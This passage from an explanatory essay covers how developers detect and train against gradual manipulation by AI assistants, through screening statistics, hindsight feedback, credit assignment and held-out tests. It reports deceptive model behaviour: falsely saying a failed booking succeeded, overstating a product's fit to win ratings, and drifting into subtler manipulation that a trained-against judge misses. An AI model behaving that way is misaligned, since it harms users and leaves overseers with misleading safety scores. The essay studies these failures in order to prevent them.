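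A second stage checks the flagged users more closely, for instance by having a different model fill in a form for each of a user's conversations. If this keeps 90% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false ones, 720 true and about 500 false cases remain, so 59% of the flags are now correct. Reading these 1,220 histories would take people about 2,700 hours, instead of 24,000 for all 10,790. The second stage also spares thousands of unaffected users from having a stranger read their conversations.

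But if both stages react to the same affectionate phrases, the second might clear only half of the false flags, and only 13% of the remaining flags would be correct. Neither stage finds the 200 affected people the screen missed. Random checks of unflagged users won't find many of them either, since only about 1 in 4,900 unflagged users is affected.

The raw number of flags is also a poor way to follow a trend. If the number of affected users rose by 50%, from 1,000 to 1,500, the number of flags would rise by less than 4%. A small change in the screen's false alarm rate could easily hide that increase.

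### Approval arrives before the harm

Reviewers can find a harmful pattern after release, but the more basic task is to avoid training it into the model. Developers usually collect approval right after a reply, while the harm may take weeks to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, gives a practical reason for it. Ratings from a single session are cheap to collect and easy to train on, whereas developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and have trouble turning them into frequent training signals. Both papers present arguments rather than experiments, but Kirk and colleagues' trial supports them because it found that the appeal of warmer AI faded over the month.

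The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues show how this timing can reward deception. In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to react badly to news of an error. After training on their feedback, the model often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. If a traveller gives a thumbs-up before discovering at the airport that there is no ticket, training on that rating rewards the model for lying.

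Scoring the whole conversation instead of each reply helps somewhat. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, does this and has the judge quote the sentence that best shows each failure. Only 6% of the quoted sentences came from the first reply, and well over half came from the last two. The failures may have begun earlier, because the judge quotes the clearest sentence, so a mild failure that got worse would count as a late one. Even so, a score for the first reply alone would miss most of them. But a conversation score is given when the conversation ends, which is too early for the traveller and for a user who regrets a subscription two months later.

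### Feedback with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested feedback given after the outcome. Their chatbots advised customers who couldn't see all of a product's features. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the conversation straight away. In hindsight training, another language model first simulated what happened next, such as whether the television the customer had bought met their needs, and the customer then rated the conversation.

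This changes what the model learns. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a television has a 20% chance of being suitable, buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On-the-spot ratings therefore favour the false claim over an honest answer that leads to no purchase, while ratings given after the outcome favour the honest answer. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot can't improve its score by raising the customer's hopes.

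Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people, whom they gave a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

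On-the-spot ratings couldn't distinguish the two models, although one left customers far worse off. That is strong evidence against using such ratings alone when the user depends on the assistant for facts.

It is less clear how well hindsight would work for the lonely man. The shoppers learned within minutes whether a product met a fixed requirement, while his friendships might take months to weaken, and his standards could change in the meantime. Someone would also have to simulate those months, and if the simulation wrongly showed that quiet evenings at home leave people happy, the assistant would learn to recommend such evenings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated situations will need more adaptive simulations.

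### Tracing a late outcome to early messages

Suppose the developer does learn that the lonely man has stopped ringing his friends. It still has to work out which of the assistant's two hundred replies to discourage. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *UserRL* (2025), which trains models to interact with users, compares several ways of spreading rewards over turns. One gives every turn the same reward. Another, called reward-to-go, gives each turn the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

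R(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at turn t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes after the man's last reply and γ is 0.99, his first reply gets 13% as much credit as his last. If γ is 0.95, it gets about 0.004%, so the early sessions would have almost no effect on training. If γ is 1, every reply gets the same credit, and the assistant's suggestion to ring a friend in session two gets as much blame as its invitation to stay in during session nineteen.

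More data helps isolate the effect of a single message, but the amount needed may be enormous. Suppose twenty invitations together reduce calls to friends by 0.1 standard deviations, and each contributes equally. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect the effect of all twenty, but about 630,000 per group to detect the effect of one. A developer can therefore find out whether one version of an assistant is worse than another with far less data than it would need to identify which message caused the harm.

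Some recent methods estimate progress after every reply instead of waiting for the final outcome. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to give emotional support to simulated users. A judge tracked each user's unmet emotional needs as a distance from being fully supported. If the distance went from 10 to 7, then 8, then 3, the three replies would earn immediate rewards of 3, −1 and 5. Adding up the rewards from each reply onwards gives 7, 4 and 5. The second reply made things slightly worse but came before a large improvement, so it could have been a useful hard question or a mistake that the next reply repaired. To help tell these apart, the method compares each total with the totals from other sampled conversations at the same turn, then combines the result with the immediate reward.

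On a test of emotional support in long conversations, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after training with one score per conversation, and 84.2 with this method. Another method given the same reply-by-reply rewards reached 78.3. This is good evidence that assigning credit reply by reply helps a model reach a goal within a conversation. But the goal here was to satisfy the user's emotional needs during the conversation, and the lonely man's assistant might score very well on that.

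In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models using the user's next message as evidence about the assistant's preceding actions, along with a check of whether the whole task succeeded. Compared with training on the final outcome alone, this raised average scores on tool-use tasks by 5.9 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 10.2 points for one with 14 billion. The user's reaction is useful when a complaint usually means that something went wrong. With manipulation, a pleased reply may mean that the tactic worked, so the method would need a final check that measures the harm.

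For now, it is probably safer to use long-term results to choose between whole versions of an assistant. For example, the company with the paid plan could reject a memory system that increases regretted purchases, even without knowing which recommendation caused each one.

### Why a training target becomes a weaker test

A developer that has a good measure of manipulation will be tempted to train against it, which can make the measure less reliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies are manipulative and a judge catches 80% of them, so it flags 8% of all replies. The developer penalizes flagged replies until only 1% are flagged. If the model has partly switched to tactics the judge doesn't recognize, 6% of replies might still be manipulative. Manipulation would then have fallen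 by only 40%, even though flags fell by about 88%, and the judge would catch only one manipulative reply in six.

Training against a measure can make a model safer and still make its score misleading. Williams and colleagues found signs of this. When they mixed safety examples into the training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the models did better on safety tests. Using language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

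That is a good reason to hold some measures back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example involving jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in each of its fixed tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. If Astra had learned to resist only the familiar attacks, it should have refused the unfamiliar ones less often.

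For manipulation, a developer could train on one set of labels and simulated users, and hold back a different codebook, the paired memory tests and the surveys of real users for testing. The people who train the model shouldn't see the held-back examples or use the held-back score to choose between many versions. If twenty versions are equally good, the one with the highest score will look nearly two standard errors better than it is. When a version fails, the developer can look for the cause in other data, fix it, and write new test cases, since the old ones have influenced the model.

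If developers hold a measure back for testing, they can't use it in training, where it could reduce harm. Whether to hold it back depends on how good their other measures are. If they have only one trustworthy measure of long-run influence, it would make sense to keep that one for testing.

### What developers test before release

Since 2025, developers have added tests for long-run influence, mostly as tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing. In OpenAI's first published results, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, where 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI builds these tests from cases that existing models handled badly, which puts older models at a disadvantage and may explain part of the improvement.

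OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that the long test conversations typically contain many earlier turns in which a past model behaved badly, after which the new model has to respond well. This tests whether the new model can recover from another model's mistakes, but not whether it would gradually make the same mistakes itself.

In March 2026, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests that come closer to this. A simulated user responds to what the model says, so the conversation can develop in different directions. The models OpenAI compared scored from 0.945 to 0.992 for emotional reliance, which leaves little room to detect further improvement. OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Newer models don't always do better; for example, on a separate test for voice models in July, OpenAI reported 0.82 for GPT-Live-1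 and 0.88 for its predecessor.

The Astra system card, from September 2026, says that the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports that it scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among teenagers. The card also describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. For these, OpenAI sometimes adds a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. A review of cumulative manipulation needs to link conversations in this way, but these tests assess whether the user intends harm, not how the assistant has been influencing the user.

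Anthropic tested user well-being and behaviour over several turns before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and found the results similar to the previous model's. It also added multi-turn tests of election integrity, on which the new model gave fewer failed and borderline replies.

Google DeepMind measures effects on people as well as the model's replies. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The company's Frontier Safety Framework also has an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which tracks whether people could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. This definition seems to exclude an assistant that drifts because of a faulty memory system, since that involves no misuse. King also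 cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### After release, and beyond one conversation

OpenAI also measures how often undesired replies occur in real use. For GPT-5.1, it began measuring this in A/B tests before launch and continued afterwards. The early estimates had wide error bars because such replies are very rare. If they occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, detecting a 50% increase would take about 780,000 conversations with each version. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to do slightly worse on emotional reliance than the previous version in both the prepared tests and the A/B tests, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the A/B result. OpenAI launched the model and said it was investigating further.

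These measurements count bad replies, not changes in users. As published, most of the tests also end when the conversation does. They don't give a model weeks of memories about one user, or check two months later whether that user sees friends less. Researchers' tests are getting longer, but *SPINE* (2026), which applies pressure for up to 25 turns, still covers only one conversation.

A developer could extend its simulated-user tests without much new technology. It could run 1,000 simulated users through twenty sessions of ten replies each, with the real memory system switched on, and compare the assistant's answers to the same questions at the start and end. This would take 200,000 replies, as many as 20,000 separate ten-reply conversations. The test would show whether the assistant drifts as its memory grows, but not how real people would respond.

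From the day of release, the developer needs a held-out group of users without the memory feature, and it should survey both groups at the start and after two months. It should also decide in advance what results would make it switch the feature off. For example, it could do so if users with memory averaged at least 0.2 fewer calls a week to friends than the held-out group and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. If individual changes in weekly calls have a standard deviation of 3, detecting a difference of that size takes about 3,500 people in each group. A company with millions of users could manage that if enough of them agree to be surveyed.
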